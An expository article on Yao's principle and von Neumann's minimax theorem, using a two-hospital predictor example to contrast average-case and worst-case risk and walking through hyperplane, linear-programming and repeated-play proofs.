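# Yao's Principle and the Minimax Theorem: When Deterministic Predictors Can Stand In for Randomised Ones

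## Randomised predictors and worst-case risk

Yao's principle, which Andrew Yao published in 1977, relates randomised methods to deterministic ones. It states that the best expected loss a randomised method can guarantee on every case equals the expected loss of the best deterministic method when cases are drawn from the distribution that makes the task hardest. Yao proved this by applying to algorithms the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann had proved for two-player games in 1928. Computer scientists use the principle mainly to prove limits on randomised algorithms. To show that every randomised algorithm for a task is slow on some input, they only need to find one distribution of inputs on which every deterministic algorithm is slow on average.

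These results are sometimes summarised as saying that deterministic methods do as well as randomised ones. That is true of average risk under a fixed distribution of cases, but it can be false of worst-case risk. An example with two predictors and two cases shows the difference.

### Cases, losses and risk

A predictor is a rule that gives an output for each input, such as a spam filter or a diagnostic rule. (For tasks other than prediction, "method" or "algorithm" is a better word.) A case is whatever the predictor's builder does not control, which may be an input, a population of inputs, or the true value of an unknown quantity. Writers often say that "nature" or "an opponent" chooses the case, which in most applications just means that the builder has not been told which case will come up or how likely each one is. The loss is a number that measures how badly a predictor did on a case,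 such as an error rate, a running time or a sum of money.

A deterministic predictor always gives the same output for the same input. *Randomized Algorithms* (2017), Jeff Erickson's University of Illinois lecture notes, makes the same distinction for algorithms, where a randomised algorithm may carry out a different computation each time it gets the same input. The notes begin with a puzzle about a bolt and n nuts, exactly one of which fits. Testing the nuts in a fixed order takes n − 1 tests in the worst case, since the last nut must fit if the others don't. Picking the next nut at random each time takes (n + 1)/2 − 1/n tests in expectation, whatever the arrangement. With ten nuts, the fixed order takes 9 tests in the worst case and the random order takes 5.4 on average.

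Picking the next nut at random is equivalent to shuffling the nuts beforehand and testing them in that order. This amounts to drawing one of the many fixed-order algorithms at random and following it without any further chance. The same holds for any method that flips coins as it runs. The coins could all be flipped in advance and the results written on a list for the method to read, and given the list, the method is deterministic. So a randomised method is a random draw from a collection of deterministic ones. Singla (2022), in *Hardness*, lecture notes on Yao's principle, defines a randomised algorithm as a probability distribution over deterministic algorithms. Game theorists call such a distribution, or mixture, a mixed strategy, and an option that a player takes with certainty a pure strategy.

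The risk of a predictor on a case is its expected loss on that case, averaged over the randomness in the data and in any coin flips the predictor makes. In a drug trial, for example, the case might be the drug's true cure rate and the data the results of forty patients. The cure rate is fixed, but repeating the trial could give different results, so even a deterministic rule ("approve the drug if more than 25 patients recover") has a loss that varies from one trial to the next.

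*Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) defines the risk of a mixture on a case as the average of its members' risks on that case, weighted by the members' probabilities. If a mixture puts half its weight on a rule with risk 0.1 and half on a rule with risk 0.5, its risk is 0.3.

The worst-case risk of a predictor is its largest risk over all cases, and a minimax predictor is one whose worst-case risk is as small as possible. To find the worst-case risk, you first average the loss over the randomness in the data and the predictor, separately for each case, and then take the largest average. You don't assign probabilities to the cases.

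### Two predictors and two cases

Suppose a predictor will be used at one of two hospitals, but nobody knows which. The loss is the share of patients it misclassifies, and only two deterministic predictors are available.

| | Case 1 (first hospital) | Case 2 (second hospital) | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Predictor B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A with probability 1/3, B with probability 2/3 | 7/15 ≈ 0.467 | 7/15 ≈ 0.467 | 7/15 ≈ 0.467 |

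Someone who must commit to A or B and wants the lowest worst-case risk will choose B. The best deterministic worst-case risk is therefore 0.6.

Suppose the predictor uses A with probability p and B otherwise. On case 1 the risk is 0.2p + 0.6(1 − p), which is 0.6 − 0.4p. On case 2 it is 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p), which is 0.3 + 0.5p. As p grows, the risk on case 1 falls and the risk on case 2 rises, so the larger of the two is smallest only where they are equal. Setting 0.6 − 0.4p equal to 0.3 + 0.5p gives p = 1/3, and the risk on either case is then 7/15. Any p strictly between 0 and 0.6 still gives a lower worst-case risk than B alone.

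In *Game Theory, Alive*, Karlin and Peres (2015) solve small betting games with the same equalising step. In one of them, a player hides either one coin in his left hand or two in his right, and his opponent wins whatever is in the hand she picks. If he always hides the single coin, he can lose 1. If he hides it two thirds of the time, his expected loss is 2/3 whichever hand she picks.

Adding some of A helps, even though A has the worse guarantee, because A does well on case 1, where B does badly. Whenever one predictor has a smaller loss than another on all of the other's worst cases, mixing a little of the first into the second lowers the worst-case risk, at least when there are finitely many cases. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (von Oswald, Kobayashi et al., 2024) similarly states that some mixture is strictly better than any deterministic model if several deterministic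 models tie for the best worst-case loss and no single input is the worst for all of them. This condition isn't necessary, since B is the only deterministic optimum in the hospital example and the mixture still has a lower worst-case risk.

Choosing between A and B by coin flip lowers the worst-case risk below the 0.6 or more that each has alone, because the case is fixed before the coin is flipped. In the first hospital, the predictor's risk is therefore an average of A's 0.2 and B's 0.6, weighted by the coin's probabilities. Whoever chose the hospital may have known the whole table and the probability of one third, but could not have known how the coin would land. Von Oswald and colleagues call such an opponent an oblivious adversary, which knows the method completely but has no control over the randomness. Their example is a memory that can hold M of N items. If the system always keeps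 the first M, it fails on every question about a later item. If it keeps a random M, it fails on each question with the same probability, 1 − M/N.

Randomising no longer helps if the opponent sees the coin before picking the hospital. When the coin selects A, the opponent picks case 2, for a loss of 0.8, and when it selects B, the opponent picks case 1, for a loss of 0.6. The expected loss is 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 2/3, which is worse than the 0.6 from always using B, and no mixture can get below 0.6 against such an opponent. An oblivious opponent can force only the maximum over cases of the average loss, while one who sees the coin can force the average over coin outcomes of the maximum loss.

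The risk of 7/15 is an expectation taken before the coin flip. A hospital that flips the coin once, gets B and installs B for good has a deterministic predictor with a worst-case risk of 0.6. If it instead flips the coin for each patient, the share of errors over many patients will settle near 7/15 in either hospital.

### Two readings of "deterministic predictors suffice"

On the fixed-distribution reading, the cases come from a known distribution, and the goal is to find the predictor with the lowest average loss on it. For any mixture of deterministic predictors, the member with the lowest average loss does at least as well as the mixture, because the mixture's average loss is a weighted average of its members' average losses.

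In the example, if the hospitals are equally likely, A has an average loss of 0.5, B has 0.45 and the mixture has 7/15 (about 0.467), so B has the lowest loss. If the first hospital has probability 0.8, A has 0.32, B has 0.54 and the mixture still has 7/15, so A has the lowest loss. If that probability is 5/9, A and B tie at exactly 7/15. This is the hard distribution for the example, and von Neumann's theorem guarantees that one exists. Von Oswald and colleagues concluded that neural networks trained to minimise average loss on a fixed dataset gain nothing from using a source of random numbers, and the networks they trained this way ignored it.

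On the every-case reading, a single deterministic predictor must match the mixture's guarantee across all cases. In the example, neither A nor B does, because the lower of their worst-case risks is 0.6 and the mixture's is 7/15.

Going from one reading to the other wrongly swaps the order of "every" and "some". For every distribution of cases, some deterministic predictor does at least as well as the mixture, but it doesn't follow that one deterministic predictor does so for every distribution. The good choice was B at even odds and A at 0.8, so someone who doesn't know the odds doesn't know which to choose.

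A well-known argument about this distinction began on the internet forum LessWrong, in the comments on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, doubted that randomness ever really improves an algorithm. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, replied that randomness provably never helps on average over a fixed distribution of inputs but provably can help in the worst case. In his example, a string of n bits contains exactly n/4 ones, all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to say which half. A deterministic algorithm must look at n/4 + 1 bits in the worst case (251 for a thousand bits), because the first n/4 it looks at may all be zeros. An algorithm that looks at random positions has a 1/4 chance of finding a one each time and can stop when it does, so it needs about four looks on average, whatever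 the string or its length. (Aaronson first put the figure at two, and other commenters corrected him.)

Yudkowsky accepted the mathematics but objected to the phrase "worst case", in a complaint reprinted in *Can noise have power?* He thought the phrase hid a strange assumption, that the environment can know everything about the algorithm except its random bits, and he saw no reason to plan for that if nothing is actually hostile. Aaronson replied that computer scientists don't believe in such an environment either. They use the worst case because they don't presume to know the distribution of inputs.

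Aaronson seems to have the stronger argument. Knowing the distribution is a strong assumption, and bad cases can arise without an adversary. One commenter in the original thread gave the example of quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm whose simple deterministic versions run into their slow inputs quite often on real data. Where there is an opponent, it need not be superhuman. *The Power of Noise*, a later essay on the same dispute, observes that anyone who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors can stop losing on average by playing at random. But Yudkowsky has a point that if you really know the distribution, planning for the worst case throws that knowledge away. In the example, someone who knows that the first hospital has probability 0.8 should use A and accept the 0.8 on case 2.

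The gap on the every-case reading can be large. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) describes k inputs, all with the correct label 1, and k predictors, each of which mislabels exactly one input, different for each predictor. Each of the k populations consists of a different one of these inputs. A predictor drawn uniformly at random has risk 1/k on every population, but each individual predictor is always wrong on one of them. With k = 100, the worst-case error rate is 1% for the mixture and 100% for each of its members.

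The example also shows how much depends on which deterministic predictors are allowed. The correct label is always 1, so a predictor that always answers 1 would never err, but the example doesn't include it. Similarly, 0.6 is the best deterministic guarantee because the example allows no rule besides A and B, such as one that follows A for some patients and B for others. Looking for such a rule is an attempt to derandomise the mixture, that is, to replace it with a deterministic predictor that keeps its guarantee, exactly or nearly. This is sometimes easy. *A Design-Based Minimax Theory for Network Experiments* (2026) proves that when the loss is squared error, any estimator that uses extra coin flips has a deterministic counterpart that does at least as well on every case, so the every-case reading holds in that setting.

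## Von Neumann's minimax theorem and its proofs

In the hospital example, the builder can guarantee a risk of 7/15 by using A a third of the time. An opponent who gives the first hospital probability 5/9 can force an average loss of 7/15 on every predictor. Von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that, for every finite table of losses, the lowest risk the builder can guarantee equals the highest average loss an opponent can force.

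Suppose there are n deterministic predictors and m cases, and let L(i, j) be the risk of predictor i on case j. For a mixture p of predictors, L(p, j) is its risk on case j. For a distribution q over cases, L(i, q) is the average loss of predictor i when q generates the cases. L(p, q) averages over both. Two numbers then sum up the contest:

- The upper value is the smallest worst-case risk that any mixture has: the minimum over p of the maximum over j of L(p, j).
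- The lower value is the largest average loss that the opponent can force by committing to a distribution: the maximum over q of the minimum over i of L(i, q).

Whoever moves second in these formulas needs only a single case or a single predictor, because an average always lies between the smallest and largest numbers in it. By the theorem, the upper and lower values are equal for every finite table, and this common number is called the value, V. A mixture of predictors that achieves V is a minimax predictor, and a distribution over cases that achieves V is a hard distribution.

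### Origins

Von Neumann presented the minimax theorem to the mathematicians at Göttingen in December 1926 and published it in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928). The paper is about "games of strategy", by which he meant almost any situation where several people's choices affect each other's results. He reduced such games to tables in two steps. First he defined a strategy as a complete plan, fixed in advance, for every situation a player might meet, so that each player makes only one choice. Then he replaced the outcomes of chance events with their expected values. A table of risks arises in the same way, since a predictor is a complete plan and its risk is an expected value.

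Von Neumann's 1928 proof removes the variables one pair at a time and settles each two-variable problem with a continuity argument. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, went through the proof step by step and found no mention of fixed points or systems of linear inequalities. Many accounts, including Borwein's *A Very Complicated Proof of the Minimax Theorem* (2014) and that of Karlin and Peres, say it relies on a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a certain kind of map leaves some point unchanged. Kjeldsen grants that one can extract a fixed-point result from the 1928 argument, but that is a later reading. Von Neumann drew the connection to fixed points and inequalities in a 1937 paper about an expanding economy, and he gave a completely different proof in his 1944 book with Oskar Morgenstern.

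The French mathematician Émile Borel studied such games in the early 1920s but did not prove the theorem. In 1953 Maurice Fréchet argued that Borel was nevertheless the founder of game theory, and that the theorem mattered less than people thought because it follows easily from older results on linear inequalities. Fréchet was right that the theorem follows easily, since the proof takes about a page given a suitable fact about convex sets.

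### The easy half

Take any mixture p and any distribution q. L(p, q) is an average of the numbers L(p, j), so it is at most the largest of them. It is also an average of the numbers L(i, q), so it is at least the smallest of them. Therefore

min over i of L(i, q) ≤ L(p, q) ≤ max over j of L(p, j).

Since this holds for every p and q, the lower value is at most the upper value. Calder (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem*, explains the inequality by the order of moves. Each side does at least as well when it sees the other's choice before making its own. The builder has this advantage in the lower value, where it replies to a known distribution, and the opponent has it in the upper value, where it replies to a known mixture.

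The reverse inequality is harder to prove because it swaps "every" and "some", which fails for single predictors. The lower value allows a different predictor for each distribution, while the upper value requires a single mixture that works for every case. Without mixing, the two sides differ. An opponent who must name a hospital first can force a loss of only 0.3, by naming the second hospital, while a builder who must name a predictor first can guarantee only a loss of at most 0.6.

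Calder gives an even smaller example. One player picks x, which must be −1 or 1, and wants the product xy to be large. The other picks any y between −1 and 1 and wants the product to be small. If x is chosen first, the reply y = −x gives −1, but if y is chosen first, y = 0 gives 0. This gap arises because the set {−1, 1} is not convex, meaning that it doesn't contain the points between its members. If x may be any number from −1 to 1, choosing x = 0 guarantees 0 and the gap closes. Mixing does the same for predictors by adding the points between them.

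### A proof by separating hyperplanes

Karlin and Peres give a geometric proof, an approach they credit to Hermann Weyl. Each mixture has m risks, one for each case, and these are the coordinates of a point in m-dimensional space. In the hospital example, A is the point (0.2, 0.8), B is (0.6, 0.3), and the mixtures fill the line segment between them.

1. Suppose the theorem is false for some table. Then the upper value is larger than the lower value, and some number λ lies strictly between them. Subtract λ from every loss. All the averages fall by λ, so the upper value is now positive and the lower value negative.
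2. Let K be the set of points that some mixture matches or beats, that is, the risk points of all mixtures together with every point that is at least as bad in each coordinate. K is convex, because blending two mixtures blends their risks in the same proportions. It is also closed, which means that it includes its own boundary.
3. The origin is not in K. If it were, some mixture would have a risk of zero or less on every case, and the upper value would not be positive.
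4. Since K is closed, it has a point z nearest to the origin, and z is not the origin itself. Take any other point w in K. The segment from z to w lies in K, so moving a small fraction h of the way along it can't bring us closer to the origin. Writing z·w for the sum of the products of matching coordinates, this gives |z|² ≤ |z|² + 2h z·(w − z) + h²|w − z|². Cancel |z|², divide by 2h and let h shrink to zero. What remains is z·w ≥ |z|², which is positive.
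5. No coordinate of z is negative. Any coordinate of a point in K can grow without limit and the point stays in K, so a negative coordinate in z would make z·w negative for some w.
6. Divide z by the sum of its coordinates. The result is a probability distribution q over the cases. Every predictor's risk point is in K, so by step 4 every predictor has a positive average loss under q. But then the lower value is positive, which contradicts step 1.

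The hyperplane in the title is the flat surface through z perpendicular to the line from the origin to z. It separates K from the origin, and its direction gives the distribution q.

The construction works for any λ below the upper value. In the hospital example, taking λ = 0.4 moves A to (−0.2, 0.4) and B to (0.2, −0.1). The point of K nearest to the origin is then about (0.073, 0.059). Its coordinates are in the ratio 5 to 4, so q is the hard distribution, with probability 5/9 on the first hospital and 4/9 on the second.

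Convexity comes from mixing, and the finite table ensures that the space has finitely many dimensions and that a nearest point exists. With infinitely many predictors and cases, the theorem needs further conditions, such as those in Maurice Sion's 1958 theorem.

### The theorem as a pair of linear programs

A linear program is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear expression whose variables must satisfy linear inequalities. Finding the best mixture and finding the hard distribution are both linear programs. Let p be the probability of using A, and q the probability of the first hospital.

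| | Builder's program | Opponent's program |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | make t as small as possible | make s as large as possible |
| First constraint | 0.6 − 0.4p ≤ t (first hospital) | 0.8 − 0.6q ≥ s (predictor A) |
| Second constraint | 0.3 + 0.5p ≤ t (second hospital) | 0.3 + 0.3q ≥ s (predictor B) |
| Range | 0 ≤ p ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ q ≤ 1 |
| Solution | p = 1/3, t = 7/15 | q = 5/9, s = 7/15 |

Setting 0.8 − 0.6q equal to 0.3 + 0.3q gives the opponent's solution. The two programs are duals of each other, so every constraint in one corresponds to a variable in the other. For example, the builder's constraint for the first hospital corresponds to the opponent's probability for that hospital.

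The correspondence also gives a way to check the answer. If we multiply the builder's first constraint by 5/9 and the second by 4/9 and add them, the terms in p (−2p/9 and +2p/9) cancel, leaving 7/15 ≤ t. So no mixture has a worst-case risk below 7/15. The pairs (1/3, 2/3) and (5/9, 4/9) are enough to verify the answer without solving the problem again.

The strong duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that such a check always exists. If a program and its dual both have feasible solutions (solutions that meet the constraints), their best values are equal. The two programs for a finite table always have feasible solutions, so the minimax theorem follows. *Von Neumann's minimax theorem through Fourier-Motzkin elimination* (Voorneveld, 2024) proves the theorem without duality. It eliminates the builder's probabilities one at a time, much as p cancelled above, and gets the hard distribution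 from the multipliers.

People often call the minimax theorem and linear programming duality equivalent. The idea goes back to October 1947, when George Dantzig explained his early work on linear programming to von Neumann, who responded with an "eye-popping" lecture on duality and conjectured that the two theorems were equivalent. Dantzig published a derivation of duality from the minimax theorem in 1951. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) identifies a gap in that derivation.

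Dantzig started from a general linear program, which maximises c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, and its dual, which minimises b·y subject to yA ≥ c and y ≥ 0. He combined the two into one symmetric game, whose value is zero. An optimal strategy consists of probabilities (y, x, t), where t is a single number, that satisfy Ax ≤ tb, yA ≥ tc and b·y ≤ c·x. If t is positive, dividing x and y by t gives optimal solutions of the two programs. If b·y is strictly less than c·x, then t is zero and at least one of the programs has no feasible solution. But an optimal strategy can also have t = 0 and b·y = c·x, and then we can conclude nothing about the programs from it.

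This happens in very simple cases. Suppose the program is to maximise x₁ subject to x₁ ≤ 1, with a second variable x₂ that affects neither the objective nor the constraint. The optimal value is 1, but the strategy that puts all its probability on x₂ is optimal in Dantzig's game and has t = 0.

Dantzig knew of this gap. Assuming that some optimal strategy is always informative would fill it. Von Stengel shows that this assumption amounts to a lemma of Albert Tucker's, which leads directly to Farkas's lemma. Textbooks normally prove duality from Farkas's lemma, so the assumption is enough to prove duality without the game.

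Ilan Adler published a repair in 2013, and von Stengel gives two more direct ones. His first begins with Gordan's theorem, a result about linear equations that follows from the minimax theorem. He removes from the equations all the variables that can be positive in some solution, applies Gordan's theorem to the rest, and so proves Tucker's result rather than assuming it. His second repair adds a row to Dantzig's game. In a strategy that achieves zero, the new row forces the probabilities in x and y to add up to at most Mt, for a suitably large M. That rules out t = 0, so the useless strategy on x₂ is no longer optimal. If either program is infeasible, the new game has a positive value, and the other player's optimal strategy proves the infeasibility.

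The gap was only in the derivation of duality from the minimax theorem. The hospital calculation illustrates the reverse derivation, which is sound.

### A proof by repeated play

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, found a different kind of proof, in which two players repeat the same game and their average play approaches a solution. Koehler (2026), in *Playing games with the exponentially weighted forecaster*, gives a version with a smaller error. This version assumes that all losses lie between 0 and 1, but losses can always be rescaled to fit that range.

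The builder gives each of the n predictors a weight of 1. In every round, three things happen:

- The builder uses the mixture in which each predictor's probability is proportional to its weight.
- The opponent sees this mixture and picks the case on which its risk is largest.
- The builder multiplies each predictor's weight by exp(−η × its loss on that case), where η is a small positive number, so predictors that did badly lose influence.

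Let S be the builder's total loss over T rounds, and let S* be the total loss of the single predictor that turns out best on the cases the opponent picked. The proof needs S to be not much larger than S*, and the sum of the weights shows this. The sum starts at n. In a round where the mixture's risk is r, the sum shrinks at least by the factor exp(−ηr + η²/8), by a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding. After T rounds it is therefore at most n × exp(−ηS + Tη²/8). It is also at least the weight of the best predictor alone, which is exp(−ηS*). Comparing logarithms gives

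S ≤ S* + ln(n)/η + Tη/8.

The choice η = √(8 ln(n)/T) minimises the sum of the last two terms. Dividing the bound by T shows that the builder's average loss per round is at most the best predictor's average loss plus √(ln(n)/(2T)).

Average the builder's mixtures over all rounds, and let q be the distribution that gives each case the fraction of rounds in which the opponent picked it. The average mixture has a risk of at most S/T on any fixed case, because the opponent picked the worst case in every round. So the upper value is at most S/T. S*/T is the lowest average loss that any predictor has under q, so it is at most the lower value. Together, these bounds show that the upper value exceeds the lower value by at most √(ln(n)/(2T)). The two values don't depend on T, and the error term goes to zero as T grows, so the upper value cannot exceed the lower value.

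The builder needs to compete only against single predictors, because the finished record of cases is a fixed distribution, and no mixture of predictors does better on a fixed distribution than the best single one.

With the two hospitals and T = 100, η is about 0.235. The builder starts by mixing A and B equally. The second hospital is then the worse case, with a risk of 0.55, and the opponent picks it six times in a row while the weight of A falls. By the seventh round the probability of A is just below 1/3, and the opponent switches to the first hospital. The choices then settle into a cycle of nine rounds, five at the first hospital and four at the second, which matches the hard distribution. Over all 100 rounds the opponent picks the first hospital 52 times. The builder's average mixture uses A with probability 0.337 and has a worst-case risk of 0.468, while both predictors have an average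 loss of at least 0.456 under the 52–48 distribution. The value, 0.467, lies between these two bounds, and the gap between them is well below the guaranteed error of 0.059.

The number of rounds needed, T, grows only with the logarithm of the number of predictors and does not depend on the number of cases. For 100 predictors and an error of 0.05, T has to be about ln(100)/(2 × 0.05²), or roughly 920. A million predictors would take about 2,760 rounds, only three times as many. Freund and Schapire's original error term, √(2 ln(n)/T) + ln(n)/T, would require almost 3,900 rounds for 100 predictors. Letting both sides learn by reweighting also works, but Abernethy and Quenon show in *Game Theory III* that it doubles the error bound compared with an opponent who always gives the best reply.

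The builder needs to see only the losses on each case as it comes up, not the whole table. The weighting rule comes from research on online prediction with expert advice, in which a forecaster combines several advisers without knowing which to trust.

### How many predictors a good mixture needs

In T rounds of repeated play the opponent uses at most T cases, so with n predictors, about ln(n)/(2ε²) cases are enough for a distribution that forces a loss within ε of the value. Similarly, if there are m cases and the losses lie between 0 and 1, some mixture of about ln(m)/(2ε²) equally likely predictors has a worst-case risk within ε of the value. Lipton and Young proved this directly in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, and Ingo Althöfer found it independently.

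The proof draws k predictors at random from an optimal mixture, allowing repeats, and gives each draw equal probability. On any one case, the expected average loss of the k draws is at most V. By another of Hoeffding's inequalities, the chance that their average loss is V + ε or more is at most exp(−2kε²). There are m cases, so the chance that this happens on at least one of them is at most m × exp(−2kε²). When k is larger than ln(m)/(2ε²), this bound is less than 1, so some draw of k predictors must have an average loss below V + ε on every case. When k is at least ln(m)/ε², the chance of failure is at most 1/m, so with 100 cases a random draw would succeed at least 99% of the time.

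For a million cases and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 2,760 predictors, even if the optimal mixture spreads its probability over billions of them. We can therefore write down near-optimal strategies for games too large to solve. *Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives* (2026) uses the bound this way for games where a full mixed strategy could need exponentially many numbers.

The bound can be much larger than necessary. In the example from Larsen and colleagues with 100 predictors, each of which always fails on its own population, the value is 0.01. An equal mixture of 17 predictors has a worst-case risk of 1/17, or about 0.059, which is within 0.05 of the value, while the bound is 922. For other games the logarithm is unavoidable. *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* measures the error as a proportion of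 the value, and its lower bound matches Lipton and Young's result up to a constant factor.

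## Yao's principle: what it states and why it holds

Yao published his principle in a 1977 conference paper, *Probabilistic computations: Toward a unified measure of complexity*. At the time, researchers had two ways of bringing chance into the study of algorithms. They could assume that the inputs are random and work out how fast a deterministic algorithm is on average, or they could assume nothing about the inputs and let the algorithm flip coins, an idea that Michael Rabin had popularised. Yao wanted to know how the two resulting measures of difficulty are related.

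His algorithms were decision trees for graphs. A graph is a set of points, some pairs of which are joined by lines, and the task is to find out whether it has some property, such as being all in one piece. The algorithm picks a pair of points, learns whether a line joins them, and chooses the next pair in the light of the answers so far. Its cost is the number of pairs it checks. Brent (1994), in *Uses of Randomness in Computation*, sets out the two measures that Yao defined:

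- The randomised complexity of a property is the smallest worst-case expected cost that a randomised algorithm can have.
- The distributional complexity is the largest average cost that a distribution over graphs can force on every deterministic algorithm.

These are the upper and lower values of a table with a row for each decision tree and a column for each graph. The table is finite because checking a pair twice gives no new information, so no tree needs more steps than there are pairs. With ten points there are 45 pairs and 2⁴⁵ graphs, about 35 trillion. That table is too large to write out, but von Neumann's theorem applies to any finite table, so the two measures are equal.

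Brent adds that this should not discourage anyone from using randomised algorithms, and that Yao's model is very restrictive. The number of points is fixed, so an algorithm can store precomputed answers without penalty, and no property takes more work to test than checking every pair. The argument does not depend on graphs, though. Lipton and Young define both measures for any finite class of programs and any finite class of inputs, and both measures equal the value of the resulting table.

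### The two forms

As before, L(i, j) is the risk of deterministic method i on case j, p is a mixture of methods and q is a distribution over cases. The principle has a weak form and a strong form.

The inequality: for every mixture p and every distribution q,

min over i of L(i, q) ≤ max over j of L(p, j).

The equality: if there are finitely many methods and cases,

max over q of min over i of L(i, q) = min over p of max over j of L(p, j).

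The left side of each line has only deterministic methods facing random cases, and the right side has a randomised method facing its worst case. The inequality means that any distribution over cases gives a lower bound on the worst-case risk of every randomised method. The equality means that at least one distribution gives a bound equal to the lowest worst-case risk that a randomised method can achieve.

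The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes this as a game for money in *Favorite Theorems* (2006), a post on his blog Computational Complexity. Alice picks a deterministic algorithm, Ian picks an input, and Alice pays Ian one dollar for each unit of cost. If both may randomise, Alice can ensure that her expected payment is at most the value of the game, and Ian can ensure that it is at least that value.

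### Proving the inequality

The inequality is the easy half of von Neumann's theorem. The average loss L(p, q) lies between its two sides, because we can average over methods first or over cases first. Both orders add up the same products p(i) × q(j) × L(i, j), so they give the same number.

Suppose the builder in the hospital example uses A or B with equal probability, and the two hospitals are equally likely. The mixture's risks at the two hospitals are 0.4 and 0.55, which average 0.475. A and B have average losses of 0.5 and 0.45, which also average 0.475. So the mixture's average loss lies between B's average loss and the mixture's larger risk, 0.45 ≤ 0.475 ≤ 0.55.

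This direction needs no minimax theorem. *Randomization can be as helpful as a glimpse of the future* (2015), which applies the principle to algorithms that must respond to requests as they arrive, points out that it relies only on interchanging the order of summation. For the same reason, the sets of methods and cases don't have to be finite. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) states the inequality for arbitrary sets of actions, provided that costs are never negative. This condition matters because an infinite sum with both positive and negative terms can change value when the terms are added in a different order.

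Each choice of q gives a bound for the hospitals:

| Probability of first hospital | Average loss of A | Average loss of B | No mixture has a worst-case risk below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5/9 | 7/15 | 7/15 | 7/15 ≈ 0.467 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Every number in the last column is a true bound, though a badly chosen distribution gives a weaker one. We can also get close to the value without solving for it exactly. Walzer (2025), in *Probability and Computing*, a lecture course at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, pairs the lower bound from a distribution with the upper bound from any mixture. For example, even odds on the hospitals and an even mix of A and B place the value between 0.45 and 0.55.

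The deterministic method on the left of the inequality may be designed with full knowledge of q. A bound that holds only for methods designed without that knowledge proves nothing about randomised ones. Lower bounds are therefore hard to prove, because they must hold even for a method built specifically for q.

Walzer illustrates the table of algorithms and inputs with the sorting of three numbers x, y and z, where each entry is the number of comparisons made. One algorithm compares x with y, then y with z, and then z with x if the order is still unclear. It takes two comparisons if the order is x < y < z and three if it is y < z < x. Another algorithm starts by comparing y with z, and takes three comparisons for the first order and two for the second.

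Suppose all six orders of three items are equally likely. Whichever pair a deterministic algorithm compares first, three orders remain possible. A second comparison splits those three into two groups, so it can single out at most one of them. So at most two of the six orders are settled after two comparisons, and the other four need at least three. The average is at least (2 × 2 + 4 × 3)/6 = 8/3, or about 2.67. By Yao's inequality, every randomised algorithm therefore needs at least 8/3 comparisons in expectation on some order.

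This bound is exact. If an algorithm shuffles the names x, y and z before it starts, it is equally likely to face each of the six orders, whatever the true order is. With this shuffle, the first algorithm above takes 8/3 comparisons in expectation on every input, while a deterministic algorithm takes 3 on its worst input.

### From von Neumann's theorem to the equality

Von Neumann's theorem, in its original form, lets both sides mix:

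min over p of max over q of L(p, q) = max over q of min over p of L(p, q).

There are no single methods or single cases in this line. To get Yao's equality, we have to replace the inner mixture on each side with a single choice. On the right, q is already fixed when the builder picks p. The best single method then does as well as any mixture, so

min over p of L(p, q) = min over i of L(i, q).

The same argument on the left-hand side replaces the opponent's inner distribution with a single worst case. Substituting both results into von Neumann's theorem gives Yao's equality.

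Lecture notes from a University of Pennsylvania course state that "a player's best response need never be randomized". Computer scientists often call the resulting version of the minimax theorem Loomis's theorem, after a 1946 paper by the mathematician Lynn Loomis. Von Stengel reproduces a half-page proof of the minimax theorem itself from the same paper.

The proof replaces randomised methods with deterministic ones only at this step, where it passes from a mixture to its best member. Von Neumann's theorem justifies the difficult part of the proof, swapping the order of the two choices, but it leaves mixtures on both sides. The proof of the weak form uses the same step.

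We can't replace the builder's other mixture, the outer p on the left, with a single predictor, because the builder chooses it before the opponent replies. In the hospital example, doing so would raise the left side from 7/15 to 0.6, and the equality would fail.

### The easy half and the full principle

Most papers that cite Yao's principle use only the inequality, as Eric Blais notes in *Minimax Principle* (2025), University of Waterloo lecture notes on randomised complexity. He thinks the inequality is more accurately called the "easy (or even perhaps trivial) direction" of the principle, which in full is "something much stronger".

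Recent work supports his view. *Transpose-free linear algebra* (2026) proves limits on algorithms that can multiply vectors by a matrix but not by its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged). It cites "Yao's minimax principle", states only the inequality, and then looks for hard distributions of matrices. The cost is the chance of failure in one application and the size of the error in another. The theorem that *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* credits to Yao's 1977 paper is also only the inequality. The inequality is all that a lower bound needs, but presenting it as Yao's principle makes the principle look deeper than it is in these proofs and hides how few conditions they require.

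The easy half also holds for restricted kinds of algorithm, such as tests that must fix all their questions in advance, an example given in lecture slides from Boston University. If every randomised test of this kind is a mixture of deterministic tests of the same kind, the proof above works unchanged, and you only have to defeat the deterministic ones.

The equality guarantees that the method can always reach the true bound. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) calls the method "complete" for this reason, and adds that one "only" needs to find the right distribution, though the equality doesn't show how to find it. If a researcher is stuck at a weak bound, then either a better distribution or a better randomised algorithm exists. Without the equality, the weak bound could be the best that any distribution gives even though no randomised algorithm comes near it.

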